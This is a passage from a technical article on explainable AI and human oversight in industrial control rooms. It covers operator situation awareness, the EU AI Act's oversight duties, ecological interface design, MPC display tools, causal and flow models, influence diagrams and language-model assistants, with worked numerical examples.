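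The experiment cannot test her argument about skill. The participants had less than an hour of training, so they had little skill to lose, and the test was over in an afternoon. Operators might lose their feel for the process over months of following advice, as one practitioner says they do with model predictive control (MPC). To test this, researchers would have to remove the advice at intervals and measure how well the same operators manage without it.

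Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it can consider more variables than a person, the operator cannot fully check its decisions by repeating the reasoning. A shortened explanation of that reasoning is quicker to read, but it may leave out the variable that was wrong.

### Would professional operators react the same way?

Professional operators have years of practice and a detailed mental model, so they might lose less awareness than students do. They may also find the advice less useful, because they already know what to do in ordinary failures.

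Some of the nuclear evidence has the same limitation as the formaldehyde experiment. Hsieh and colleagues tested software that helps operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. In their 2012 experiment with 32 graduate students, as Abbas and colleagues summarise it, the software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and also reduced mental workload. But the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected the reduction in situation awareness that the formaldehyde study suggests.

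Laboratory experiments had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware and less able to cope when the automation fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find this trade-off when they studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The loss of awareness is therefore not inevitable, and results from students with an hour of training may overstate it for a professional crew.

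Experienced operators still face this risk. The trained nuclear crews that Massaiu analysed could also get stuck following a procedure literally, and a short list of steps from an AI could narrow their attention in the same way. But crews have a protection that the formaldehyde participants lacked, because one person can follow the steps while another watches the whole plant.

### The oversight that EU law expects

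The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as one safeguard for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the overseer can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. Article 26 adds that the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

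These duties cover relatively few plant systems. Annex III of the Act lists one category of high-risk AI, which includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI model with a safety function at a power station could fall into this category. Refineries, pulp mills and chemical plants are not themselves on the list. The second category covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if an outside body must assess the product. Software that only recommends a steam flow to save energy would usually fall outside both categories. The formaldehyde advisor would probably not count as high-risk under Annex III even if it were used in a real chemical plant.

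In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties under the Act. The start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 recognises that people may rely on AI too much, which is more realistic than assuming that a person in the control room is enough protection. But knowing about this tendency does not give operators the time or knowledge to correct it. During the third failure, participants had a flood of alarms, a reactor to cool and advice that kept changing. They were entitled to ignore the advice, but to decide whether they should, they would have had to diagnose the failure independently, and having the advice gave them a reason not to.

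The effect of stopping an AI system also depends on what it controls. Operators can ignore a system that only makes suggestions, with no immediate consequences, but stopping one that controls the valves hands the whole unit back to the crew, possibly close to several limits at once. The same thing happens when operators turn off model predictive control (MPC) during an upset.

Abbas and colleagues trained a model to predict from the plant's logs when a participant would fail, and report 95.8% accuracy for the alarm flood. They propose that when the model predicts failure, their software could offer to take over, but would do so only after the operator confirms. Human oversight could then become a formality, because the operator would have to give informed consent just when the model predicts that they can't cope.

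Plants could test in a simulator whether their oversight works before they depend on it. They could give a crew correct advice in several upsets and wrong advice in one, and ask the operators after each action what will change next and why. Operators who can answer can check the advice against what they expect to happen. Even if they can't, the oversight may still meet the formal requirements of Article 14 if the screen has an explanation and a stop button.

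## How can operators' expertise shape what an explanation shows?

Operators must know how the parts of the plant affect each other to predict what an action will change, but most control room screens don't show this, so operators have to remember it. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes visits to three refineries with different control systems. The systems supplied measurements that operators had to combine themselves, and none helped them reach a decision.

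An importance chart on an operator's screen adds one more piece of information to combine with the rest. Designers can produce better explanations if they first learn how operators reason and what the plant physically allows. Interviews and observation work well for learning how operators reason, but identifying the physical limits requires an analysis of the plant.

### Learning from people at work

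In a contextual inquiry, a researcher watches someone at work and asks about what just happened. Zhang and colleagues used this method at the two Swedish pulp mills. It picks up habits that operators might not think to mention in a meeting, such as plotting related variables over the last eight hours.

But short visits will probably miss rare events. If a unit has 20 upsets a year at random times, each lasting two hours, the chance that at least one of ten one-hour visits overlaps with an upset is only about 7%. A design based only on these visits will therefore mostly suit shifts without upsets.

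Cognitive task analysis can fill some of this gap. The researcher asks an expert to go through a difficult past event step by step, and at each point asks what they noticed, what they expected and what a beginner would have missed. Klein interviewed fire commanders in much this way. The method covers events that no observer saw, but it relies on memory, and experts cannot always say what they recognised.

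### From the purpose of a digester down to its valves

Work domain analysis starts from the plant instead of the person. It describes a plant section at several levels, from its purpose down to its equipment, and links each level to the next. Rasmussen developed the usual five-level scheme. For the digester in a pulp mill, it might look like this:

| Level | Digester |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pulp with a Kappa number near 30, at a rate the rest of the mill can handle, made safely and cheaply |
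| Laws and balances | Mass and heat entering, leaving and accumulating; lignin dissolved by heat and alkali |
| Functions | Soaking the chips, heating, cooking, washing, discharging |
| Equipment | Feeders, pumps, heaters and valves, with their capacities |
| Condition and location | The heater that tends to foul, the valve that sticks in cold weather, and where to find them |

Going down a level shows how the plant achieves something, and going up shows why it matters. If Kappa is rising, for example, either the chips contain more lignin than usual or the digester is dissolving less of it. If the heat balance shows that the chips are absorbing too little heat, the operator can concentrate on the heating function, and then on the heater, its steam valve and its pump. A field operator may find scale inside the heater. An operator who wants to take the pump out for repair can follow the links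 upwards to see what the digester would lose.

A task analysis, by contrast, lists the steps, information and goals at each stage of the work. It can specify what an operator needs during a grade change, but it covers only tasks the analyst foresaw. The digester's heat balance also holds in unforeseen situations, although it does not specify what the operator should do first or how quickly. The EXPLAIN Project used both methods and recommends work domain analysis for complex plants because it derives tasks from the functions the system has to support, and so keeps operators within safe and efficient limits.

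Because neither analysis determines what to show on the screen, the project's guidebook recommends writing each requirement as a question a user might ask. For the anomaly dashboard at the Boxberg power station, the questions included whether the problem had happened before, where it was coming from and how the signal should have looked. The designers answered these with similar past anomalies, the ring chart and the curve for normal operation, respectively.

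Framing a requirement as a question also lets designers test whether operators can answer it from the screen. A requirement such as "show feature importance" is met once the chart appears, even if nobody can use it.

### Showing physical limits directly

Ecological interface design, developed by Vicente and Rasmussen around 1990, turns a work domain analysis into a display. The display shows the physical relationships between measurements instead of listing them, so operators can see when a relationship no longer holds.

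A tank provides a simple example. If its cross-section is A and its level is h, the level changes at the rate

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

If a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres has an inflow of 50 cubic metres per hour and an outflow of 45, its level should rise by half a metre per hour. An ordinary screen shows the two flows and the level as three separate numbers. An ecological display might draw the flows as two bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows which way the level should be moving, and the actual level moves beside it. If the line slopes towards "rising" while the level stands still, the operator can see without doing the calculation that either the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong.

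Such a display explains the plant rather than an AI model, which is what operators wanted when they read importance scores as causes. It also helps them tell a process change from a faulty sensor, an everyday problem in their work. However, it requires known physics and enough instruments. For example, a balance cannot show that the latest wood chips contain more lignin if nobody has measured the lignin.

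Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested the approach with professional operators in an industrial petrochemical simulator. He compared three displays: the existing one, an ecological display based only on work domain analysis, and another that also included information from a task analysis. The operators had to notice, diagnose and respond to several kinds of process events.

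Operators finished sooner and made fewer control actions with either ecological display than with the existing one. Those using the combined display also diagnosed faults better and scored higher on performance. Fewer control actions are usually a good sign in a slow process, where people tend to repeat a move before the first one has taken effect. Jamieson had helped design the displays he was testing, but he measured what operators did, which is rare in studies of explainable AI in plants.

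The advantage of the combined display suggests that operators need both information about the plant's physical limits and support for familiar tasks. Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) describe in a companion paper, *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, how they combined the results of the different analyses in one petrochemical display.

Ecological displays may help most in events that procedures don't cover. *Ecological interface design for a power plant feedwater subsystem* (Dinadis and Vicente, 1996) applied the approach to the part of a power station that supplies water to the boiler. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues later tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The displays improved performance in events outside the plant's design assumptions, where operators could not rely on procedures, but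 brought no such advantage in events that the procedures covered. This agrees with Rasmussen's distinction between following a known rule and reasoning from knowledge of the process.

Another test suggests how much a better screen can help. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* reports on a display that followed an industry group's guidelines for abnormal situations but was not specifically ecological. Operators who used it noticed 48% of events before the first alarm, compared with 10% for operators with a traditional display, and they dealt with the events significantly faster. The new display copied the one in those operators' own plant, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap. The test involved no AI. A developer who compares an AI tool only with a poor conventional screen could easily credit the AI with an improvement that a better screen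 would have brought.

Ecological displays are also hard to design. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007), in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, note that the principles for visual design are abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. A heat balance shows which quantities belong together, but not whether to draw them as bars, lines or areas. Two competent designers could start from the same analysis and produce displays of very different quality.

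### The MPC Elucidator

Operators need to understand both the equipment and the automatic controllers. To replace the scattered tables of model predictive control (MPC), Guerlain and colleagues designed a graphical display called the MPC Elucidator in 2002.

The designers relied on two principles. *Representation aiding* means drawing data so that important relationships are visible, such as by showing a value against its limits instead of printing three numbers. *Workspace management* means arranging the screens so that users do not have to search several pages and remember what they found. The MPC Elucidator predates most research on explaining machine learning, but it was built for the same purpose, to help people understand a complicated system's output.

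A small invented example shows why tables make this hard. Suppose a controller can change the feed f and the steam s to a column. Each extra unit of feed earns 3 and each unit of steam costs 1, so the controller looks for the changes that maximise

3f − s

subject to two limits:

f − 2s ≤ 0 (impurity)

f + s ≤ L (pressure difference)

Extra feed makes the product less pure, and extra steam makes it purer. Both raise the pressure difference across the column, which can increase by at most L more. The best solution reaches both the purity and pressure limits, with a feed increase of f = 2L/3 and a steam increase of s = L/3. With L = 6, the controller raises the feed by 4 and the steam by 2.

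Suppose the pressure instrument malfunctions and a cautious operator tightens the limit by 9. L becomes −3, and the controller cuts the feed by 2 and the steam by 1. If nobody restores the limit after the repair, the next shift will see the controller reducing production for no obvious reason and may well switch it off.

Engineers call such a tightened limit *clamped*. Guerlain and colleagues had pointed out this problem, and about two decades later Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues returned to it in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*. They describe a controller at the Burnaby refinery in Canada whose model has 44 inputs and 64 outputs. Each variable has a measured value, a target, and upper and lower limits, so someone investigating a problem may have more than 400 curves to look through.

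A good explanation in the invented example would be short: the pressure limit is restricting the feed, someone tightened it on Tuesday, and relaxing it by one unit would allow two-thirds of a unit more feed. This would be faithful, because it comes directly from the controller's calculation, and it would identify something the operator can check and change. Engineers can get the same information for a large controller by rearranging its table of effects according to which limits currently apply. Elnawawi and colleagues propose interactive charts to make the result easier to read.

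Industry contacts reported that plants had not adopted the MPC Elucidator as widely as expected. Many of the problems it addressed remain in commercial packages, which still often use static tables and message logs. A display that suits operators' work can therefore fail to spread for reasons unrelated to explanation, such as the cost of adding it to an existing control system.

### A pulp-mill prototype, from need to test

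Zhang and colleagues' digester prototype shows how designers can turn field observations into an AI explanation. After watching operators search the mill's archive for similar episodes, the team listed the operators' needs and matched each need with one or more features.

| What operators do | What the prototype provides |
|---|---|
| Keep Kappa close to its current target | A green band on the forecast chart for the desired range |
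| Look for similar situations in the past | Five past episodes in which Kappa stayed within the band |
| Compare several variables in one graph | A panel that plots chosen sensors together, and an overview of all the sensors in the model |

The designers intended operators to set the band themselves, but for the first version they fixed it at 27 to 32 after talking to experts at the mill. A red line showed the present forecast, and the five episodes appeared as lines inside the green band. When an operator clicked on an episode, bars showed how much weight the model had given to each sensor then and now. The operator could also plot past and present sensor curves together.

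In February 2024, five operators at one mill tried the prototype on site. They explored it for a few minutes and answered factual questions about the charts with a facilitator's help. They then investigated a forecast, describing possible causes and what they would do to prevent similar problems, and filled in a questionnaire.

Nearly all of the five participants used the comparison panel extensively. Four said that past episodes and feature importance together best helped them understand why the model had made its forecast. Three chose past episodes alone for deciding on an adjustment, and one chose both. This difference makes sense because a past episode can show what the crew did, while feature importance shows only what the model used.

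The sample is very small. Even if the five operators had been chosen at random, four out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%, and three out of five with 15% to 95%.

The prototype also had wrong sensor names, both in the model and on the screen. The team found this too late to correct it, so they told the participants and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The operators' preferences are therefore mostly about the format. They could like the idea of comparing episodes without being able to judge whether the comparison was right.

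Some operators were dissatisfied when the old readings did not closely match the current ones. A closer match would look more convincing, but the crew would still have to work out which difference to act on, because the method does not search for the smallest change that would bring Kappa back into range.

Showing only successful episodes can also mislead operators. Suppose the archive holds 40 situations like the present one. The crew raised the steam flow in 30 of them and left it alone in 10. Kappa returned to the band in half of each group, so the extra steam made no difference. But 15 of the 20 successful episodes involved more steam. If the screen shows five successes, three or four of them on average will involve more steam, and an operator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that more steam is the remedy.

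Showing similar episodes that ended badly would correct this impression. Even then, crews may have raised the steam only in the harder cases, so a fair comparison would also need the reasons for their decisions.

### Operators as co-designers

In Zhang and colleagues' project, researchers turned operators' needs into a design. For another Kappa forecast, Hashmati and colleagues used participatory design, in which future users also help decide what to build. They brought printed drafts to three workshops with two operators each. The operators could change the drafts and add their own ideas.

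The drafts included points and rankings for operators who gave the AI feedback, because studies had found that game-like rewards increase the use of new technology. The operators preferred shared goals to competition, and one said, "We are all working towards the same goal". The operators who later tested the mock-up were also sceptical of points, which they thought could make the model seem less serious. The final design therefore left the scores out.

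The main result was the forecast graph into which operators can drag a planned action. The design also lets them choose between several models, one of which might suit moist wood chips best. This could help when an operator knows something about the wood that the sensors do not measure, but it could also encourage operators to pick whichever forecast agrees with what they already believe. If five models predict Kappa values from 29 to 34, operators can find support for almost any expectation. A record of each model's accuracy under similar conditions would give them a better reason for their choice.

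Twelve operators took part in the project as a whole. Hashmati and colleagues note that their own drafts may have influenced the operators' ideas, and suggest starting future projects with a workshop where operators propose designs from scratch. The tests used a clickable mock-up, which was enough to find out whether operators understood the controls. They couldn't show how operators would react to a bad forecast, because the mock-up never made one.

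### Adapting to role, urgency and uncertainty

People in one plant can need quite different explanations of the same output. In *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer distinguish three users of a system that recommends settings for making complex parts. A machine operator has little time and needs to spot obvious blunders. A field expert wants to check the model against their own knowledge and find its smaller inaccuracies too. An AI expert has to find out why a prediction was wrong so they can fix the model.

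All three would use the same main screen but open different explanations. Mendoza and colleagues plan to produce these with decision trees, which approximate the opaque model using yes-or-no conditions. A three-level tree gives at most three conditions for any prediction and can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 groups of cases. A ten-level tree can distinguish up to 1,024, but the user may have to read ten conditions.

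A shorter tree is quicker to read but usually matches the model less closely. The machine operator, who has the least time to notice a problem, could therefore receive the least faithful explanation. To limit this risk, the screen could show how often the short tree matches the model, and hide the tree where they differ. Mendoza and colleagues reviewed the design with industry partners every two weeks for six months, but their position paper does not test whether tailored explanations improve decisions.

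Job titles only roughly indicate what people need from an explanation. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, proposes matching explanations to a person's expertise, the level of risk and the time pressure. Her framework draws on research about expert decisions and on workshops with interface designers, and her worked scenarios come from journalism. The idea suits a control room, where the same operator may have an hour to investigate a drifting Kappa number and, later that day, two minutes to save a reactor.

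Too much tailoring could make teamwork harder. If the control room operator and the field operator see different explanations of the same fault, they may misunderstand each other on the radio. It would be safer to show everyone the same main finding and equipment names, and to vary only how much detail follows.

Designers can also adapt the way they show uncertainty. The EXPLAIN Project considers it important because no simulation captures every disturbance, and a forecast without an error range can look more certain than it is. But only some operators understood the band that its flotation dashboard drew around the forecast. Starting from the operator's question could help. If Kappa should stay between 27 and 32 and the model forecasts 31, the operator wants to know how likely it is to stay in range. Assuming normally distributed errors, the chance is

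P(27 < K < 32) = Φ((32 − 31)/σ) − Φ((27 − 31)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical size of the error. With σ = 1, the chance is about 84%, and with σ = 3 it is about 54%. "About an even chance of staying in range" answers the question more directly than a shaded area, and nobody is likely to mistake it for the permitted limits. The number is useful only if σ comes from the model's actual errors under similar conditions, which may be hard to estimate for an unusual state.

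Past episodes also need context that the sensors did not record, such as the logbook entries that the Boxberg operators valued. In a pulp mill, an entry might note that the chips were wet or that a technician was cleaning a heater. However, crews probably write least during the busiest episodes, the ones later shifts would most want to understand.

The operators at Boxberg also wanted to open the dashboard when they needed it instead of having it always visible. They wanted the AI to alert them and let them decide what to do. This fits a process that gives them time to investigate, but a dashboard they have to open can't help them if they haven't noticed a problem.

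### What it costs to involve operators

Operators have little time to take part in design work. The EXPLAIN Project found that experienced staff are hard to recruit for it and that heavy workloads limit testing in real control rooms. The sessions were short (Hashmati and colleagues' interviews lasted 30 to 40 minutes), but a plant that runs day and night has to find cover for anyone who leaves the control room, or allow researchers in during a shift. The crews with the most process upsets, whose experience would be especially valuable, may be the least able to take part.

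A design may also fit only the plant it was developed for. Hashmati and colleagues say that their interface is specific to one process, although they expect some of their recommendations to apply more widely. A work domain analysis could make a design easier to reuse. Two digesters share the same purpose and balances, so a second mill might need to revise only the lower levels of the analysis, which describe its equipment and workarounds. The plant still has to keep those details up to date, because operators will have little confidence in an explanation that refers to a valve removed last year.

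The EXPLAIN Project advises companies to ask whether they need AI at all, since statistical models, fixed rules and human expertise are sometimes enough. A better display is sometimes enough too. If operators mainly need to see that a tank's flows and level disagree, a physical balance costs less to maintain than a neural network and is much easier to check.

The evidence for involving operators in AI design still consists mostly of operators' preferences. These preferences help designers discard a confusing chart or an unwanted points system, but they are much less useful for deciding whether an explanation improves control of the plant, because operators may prefer a display that confirms their first guess. Jamieson's experiment avoided this problem by measuring diagnoses and control actions in a simulator. Developers of AI explanations could do the same at companies with their own simulator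 centres, such as LEAG.

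## Can the AI be built to reason in the plant's own terms?

An operator can follow the calculation behind a tank balance on a screen, so it needs no separate explanation. Engineers can build some AI models in the same way, from flows, valves, heat balances and known failures, so that each step of a diagnosis refers to something the crew knows. The explanation is then part of the calculation instead of being added afterwards, as an importance score is. This requires someone to write down the plant knowledge and keep it correct.

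### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow to every variable it directly affects. *Multiple faults diagnosis using causal graph* (2012) describes how diagnosis software searches the graph for a source whose deviation would be enough to explain all the others.

A graph can distinguish the two invented plants whose records were identical. In one plant's graph, an arrow runs from the steam flow to the temperature. In the other's, arrows run from the feed to both. If the person who drew the graph was right, it shows which variables affect which, and years of records could not show that.

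Much of the graph's structure comes from piping and instrumentation diagrams. But *What is Multilevel Flow Modelling?*, a page from the Technical University of Denmark, notes that engineers draw these diagrams to describe design and construction. They give little insight into how streams, equipment and controllers affect one another during a disturbance. A controller adds an arrow from a temperature to a valve that may be some distance away. If the graph lacks that arrow, the software may wrongly identify a cooling valve as the cause of the disturbance when it has opened correctly to compensate for warm water.

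*Root-KGD* (2024) combines a graph of devices and streams with sensor data. When the inlet to a separator was blocked, the method ranked the inlet valve and the stream through it highest. Granger causality and transfer entropy, two statistical methods that infer causes from time series, identified the wrong variables. However, a simple contribution score had already ranked the pressure difference across the inlet valve first, so in this case the graph mainly helped by naming the equipment.

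Software can also learn a graph from alarm records, as in *LMT* (2026), where an arrow means that alarms in one part of the process tend to come before alarms in another. This saves experts time, but the order of alarms also depends on their limits, so an alarm with a tight limit can sound before one closer to the cause.

### Multilevel flow models

A multilevel flow model describes what equipment is for. It represents the plant as flows of material and energy, and links functions such as supplying or transporting them to the plant's goals. This resembles the work domain analysis of a digester, but in a form that software can reason with. *Translating MFM into FOL* (2018) gives the example of a pipe and a tap, where the water source and the transport of water can each have a high, low or zero flow. Rules connect neighbouring functions. For example, if the source supplies nothing, nothing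 flows through the tap. The software follows such rules backwards from alarms to possible causes.

The model can cover combinations of faults that nobody foresaw because it describes functions instead of listing failures. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) makes this argument for functional models in general and uses language models to help build them.

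Nielsen, Jespersen and colleagues (2018), in *On-line Fault Diagnosis of Produced Water Treatment with Multilevel Flow Modeling*, tested the approach on a pilot plant that separates water from oil and gas, though they ran it with only water and air. They opened a valve that should have stayed closed, so water left the separator by the wrong route. The model listed the true cause from the first alarms onwards, which would have given an operator almost five minutes to find it. But it also listed 13 to 15 other possible causes for only six or seven alarms.

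A process expert then checked all 18 causes from the lists against eight alarm states. Three fitted all eight: the open valve, a failed level controller, and too much water leaving the separator. Too much water was indeed leaving the separator, but that did not identify where it went. The expert could also discount the level controller, because its valve was closed as intended. An operator could make that check in seconds, but would first have to get through the rest of the list.

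The list was long because the rules record only that one function can affect another, not how strongly, so even a negligible influence produces a possible cause. Nielsen and colleagues suggest ranking the causes, for example with probabilities. Readable reasoning can still overload an operator. This test covered only one fault and involved no operators.

*Collaborative Decision Making using Diagnostic and Prognostic Reasoning* argues that control room and field operators should not have to learn the notation, so the models also need translating. Planning a response is harder still and required an extension to the modelling language, introduced in *Explicit representation of operator control-actions in Multilevel Flow Modeling*.

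### Balances inside the model

Engineers can also build conservation of mass and energy into a model and let it learn only what they cannot write down. For a substance in a well-mixed reactor with constant volume V, such a hybrid model might use

V · dc/dt = q · (c_in − c) + V · r(c, T)

where c is the concentration, q is the flow through the reactor, and c_in is the concentration in the feed. A neural network learns the reaction rate r from data, while the rest of the equation is fixed.

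The model can then split a change in the amount of a substance into inflow, reaction and outflow. If 50 kg enters each hour, 5 kg forms in the reaction and 52 kg leaves, then 3 kg accumulates. An operator can compare the flows with instrument readings and see whether the extra material came from the feed or the reaction. If the reaction sped up, the reason may remain hidden in the network.

The learned part can also conceal a fault. Suppose a leak removes 2 kg an hour, so only 1 kg accumulates, and engineers retrain the model before anyone notices. The network can then close the balance by estimating that only 3 kg forms. This sounds physically plausible, but the crew would look for a problem with the reaction instead of the leak.

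| Model | Knowledge it needs | What it can explain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Which variables affect which, including through controllers | The path from a source to the alarms | A missing or reversed arrow leads to the wrong source |
| Multilevel flow model | What each part of the plant is for, and which functions depend on it | Which disturbed functions could have caused the alarms | The list of causes is long and has no ranking |
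| Model with balances | Equations, equipment data and enough measurements | How much of a change came from flow, heat or reaction | The learned part absorbs leaks and instrument errors |

Using physics to train a model does not by itself make the model understandable. Evonik trained the fast models in COMPAS on a physical simulation, but a network trained on simulated data can be as opaque as any other.

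### The influence diagram behind the formaldehyde advice

Unlike these models, the software that advised participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant determined which actions to recommend. It used a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities with decisions and costs attached. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe the diagram's parts for the methanol tank.

| Part | In the methanol tank |
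|---|---|
| Chance nodes | Nitrogen flow, mass and volume of gas, pressure, and possible faults |
| Conditional probabilities | How likely each range of pressure is, given the mass and volume of gas |
| Decision nodes | Automatic or manual control, and the set point |
| Consequences and utilities | Explosion or implosion of the tank, each with a cost (about $1 million for an explosion) |

Each chance node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows leading to it, its "parents". The probability of any complete state of the tank is the product of the entries that apply:

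P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The team took many of these probabilities from physics. For the pressure table, they generated 25 values within each range of gas mass and gas volume, calculated the pressure with the gas law, and counted how often it fell into each pressure range. The mass and volume nodes also keep the table small. With ten ranges per variable, a pressure node with two parents needs 1,000 entries, compared with the million it would need with five parents.

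The software uses ten copies of the network, one for each minute, to forecast the next ten minutes. It enters the current readings, computes the expected utility of each available action and recommends the best one. Gary Klein seldom saw experts compare options in this textbook way.

To detect faults, the software looks for readings that do not belong together:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) · P(e₂) · … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

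As an invented example, suppose the control is on automatic 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but the two occur together only 1% of the time. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.05)/0.01 = 4.5, so its logarithm is positive and the software reports a conflict. It then tests whether a fault would remove the conflict. For the second failure in the experiment, its first diagnosis was a failed control valve. Ten seconds later the readings still conflicted, so it changed the diagnosis to a fault in the main nitrogen supply. An operator could follow that sequence and see which reading changed the diagnosis.

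The diagram gives ranges, so for the first failure it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. Reinforcement learning supplied the exact figure of 5.6. Abbas and colleagues explain that this part of the software was penalised in training for distance from the set points. If its value falls outside the diagram's range, the diagram takes precedence. The operator can therefore find out why the flow should be between 4 and 7, but not why it should be 5.6.

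The approach also took a lot of modelling work. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for the cooling failure alone. That model might not have covered a different fault in the same equipment.

Readable models make mistakes easier to find. The article on the diagram calls the 28 in its gas equation the molar mass of methanol, when it is that of nitrogen, and gives the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius instead of 298 kelvin. These are probably slips in the text, because the numbers in the equation are right for nitrogen at room temperature. Using 298 degrees Celsius would almost double the calculated pressure. A chemical engineer can spot such errors quickly, but can't tell that a weight in a neural network is wrong just by looking at it.

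### One alarm, worked through

An invented case shows what an operator could check. A valve has a 5% chance of being faulty. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if it is faulty and 0.02 if it is not. After the alarm, the probability of a fault is

P(fault | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

The operator can switch to a backup or wait. The penalty is 5 for a needless switch, 100 for ignoring a fault, and 0 for the right choice.

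| Step | Result | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault before the alarm | 0.05 | How often has this valve failed in similar conditions? |
| Chance of an alarm with a fault | 0.9 | Did the alarm sound in past failures? |
| Chance of an alarm without a fault | 0.02 | How many false alarms are in the log, and is anyone working on the instrument now? |
| Chance of a fault after the alarm | 0.70 | Do the valve position and the flow agree? |
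| Expected cost of switching | 0.30 × 5 ≈ 1.5 | What did earlier switches cost? |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.70 × 100 ≈ 70 | Would anything else prevent the damage? |

Nobody will search the records during an upset, so engineers and operators need to make most of these checks beforehand. The operator then mainly needs to check current information, such as whether a technician is working on the instrument.

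If a technician is present and the chance of a false alarm is 0.5 instead of 0.02, the probability of a fault drops to about 9%, but switching still costs less than waiting (4.6 versus 8.7). An operator who saw only "fault unlikely" would reasonably reject the advice to switch, so the explanation has to include the costs. In the original case, the advice would change only if ignoring a fault cost less than about 2.1, so a very rough estimate of that cost is enough.

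The calculation is less helpful for finding what its builders left out. It assumes the backup always works. It also compares only two actions, so it can never recommend sending a field operator to check the valve, which might be the best choice if there is time.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that the most accurate models are the hardest to interpret. The US defence research agency DARPA presented this trade-off when it began funding explainable AI in 2016. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off is often a myth for data with meaningful inputs, and that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

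Plant data partly fit her description. Each sensor has a name and a physical meaning, and many sensors carry overlapping information, which helps small models. But delays, feedback and changing operating conditions make relationships hard to express in a short formula.

Physical knowledge can clearly improve accuracy. Shahab and colleagues review a study of 81 production runs in which cell cultures made antibodies. It compared a hybrid of neural networks and mass balances with partial least squares, a purely statistical method. When the researchers trained the models on runs with little product and tested them on runs with more, the hybrid's error rose by 5% to 10%, and the statistical method's by 50% to 80%. This matters for plants because upsets also lie outside most of the training data. The result does not settle the dispute about readability, though, because the more accurate model was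 arguably harder to read. The hybrid contained neural networks, while partial least squares is a linear method whose coefficients anyone can inspect.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), from the chemical company SABIC, offers a more direct comparison. In this study, a general-purpose language model responded to disturbances in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The model could change set points within limits or switch on ready-made control functions, but it could not move valves directly. It kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 episodes, as did controls that engineers had designed for this plant and a simple table of rules. Basic control failed in 15 episodes.

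In the 15 episodes that basic control could not handle, the language model identified the fault every time, while the rule table did so only twice. But the table only reacted to alarm thresholds and did not attempt a diagnosis. The scoring also counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the episode. A causal graph or influence diagram would have been a stronger baseline.

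Readability therefore did not measurably impair performance in keeping this simulated plant running, where suitable responses already existed. Opaque models may well be better at diagnosing a wide range of faults, but no study has yet compared them with a good causal model on the same faults.

### Language-model assistants

Writing plant knowledge into a formal model takes a long time, but much of that knowledge already exists in procedures, manuals, logs and diagrams, which a language-model assistant can use as they are. Typically, software searches these documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

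Rossi, Filomeno and Mariani (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested this with the troubleshooting procedures of the shipbuilder Fincantieri. They found that it can help operators respond quickly to a failure, but someone needs to cross-check the recommendations before acting on them.

For piping diagrams, software must first turn the drawing into a graph that the model can search. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) tests such a system with questions such as which valves to close to isolate a tank. An answer that omits one valve would sound just as convincing as a complete one. An earlier paper, *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (2025), reports promising answers but describes invented ones as a significant obstacle to reliability.

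Assistants can also use live data. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), software turned sensor readings into sentences for GPT-4o, which quoted the values correctly and pointed out impossible ones, such as negative flows. Liang et al. (2026) let operators ask questions about a fault in ordinary language.

The information in the software's summary can matter as much as the model. Alhazmi gave the language model quantities that operators use, such as the distance to each limit and the time left before reaching it. At first the summary listed product targets and measurements without the difference between them, and the model did not respond to a requested change of product grade in three of nine episodes. Once the summary stated the difference, the model responded correctly in all nine.

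### What plants have found so far

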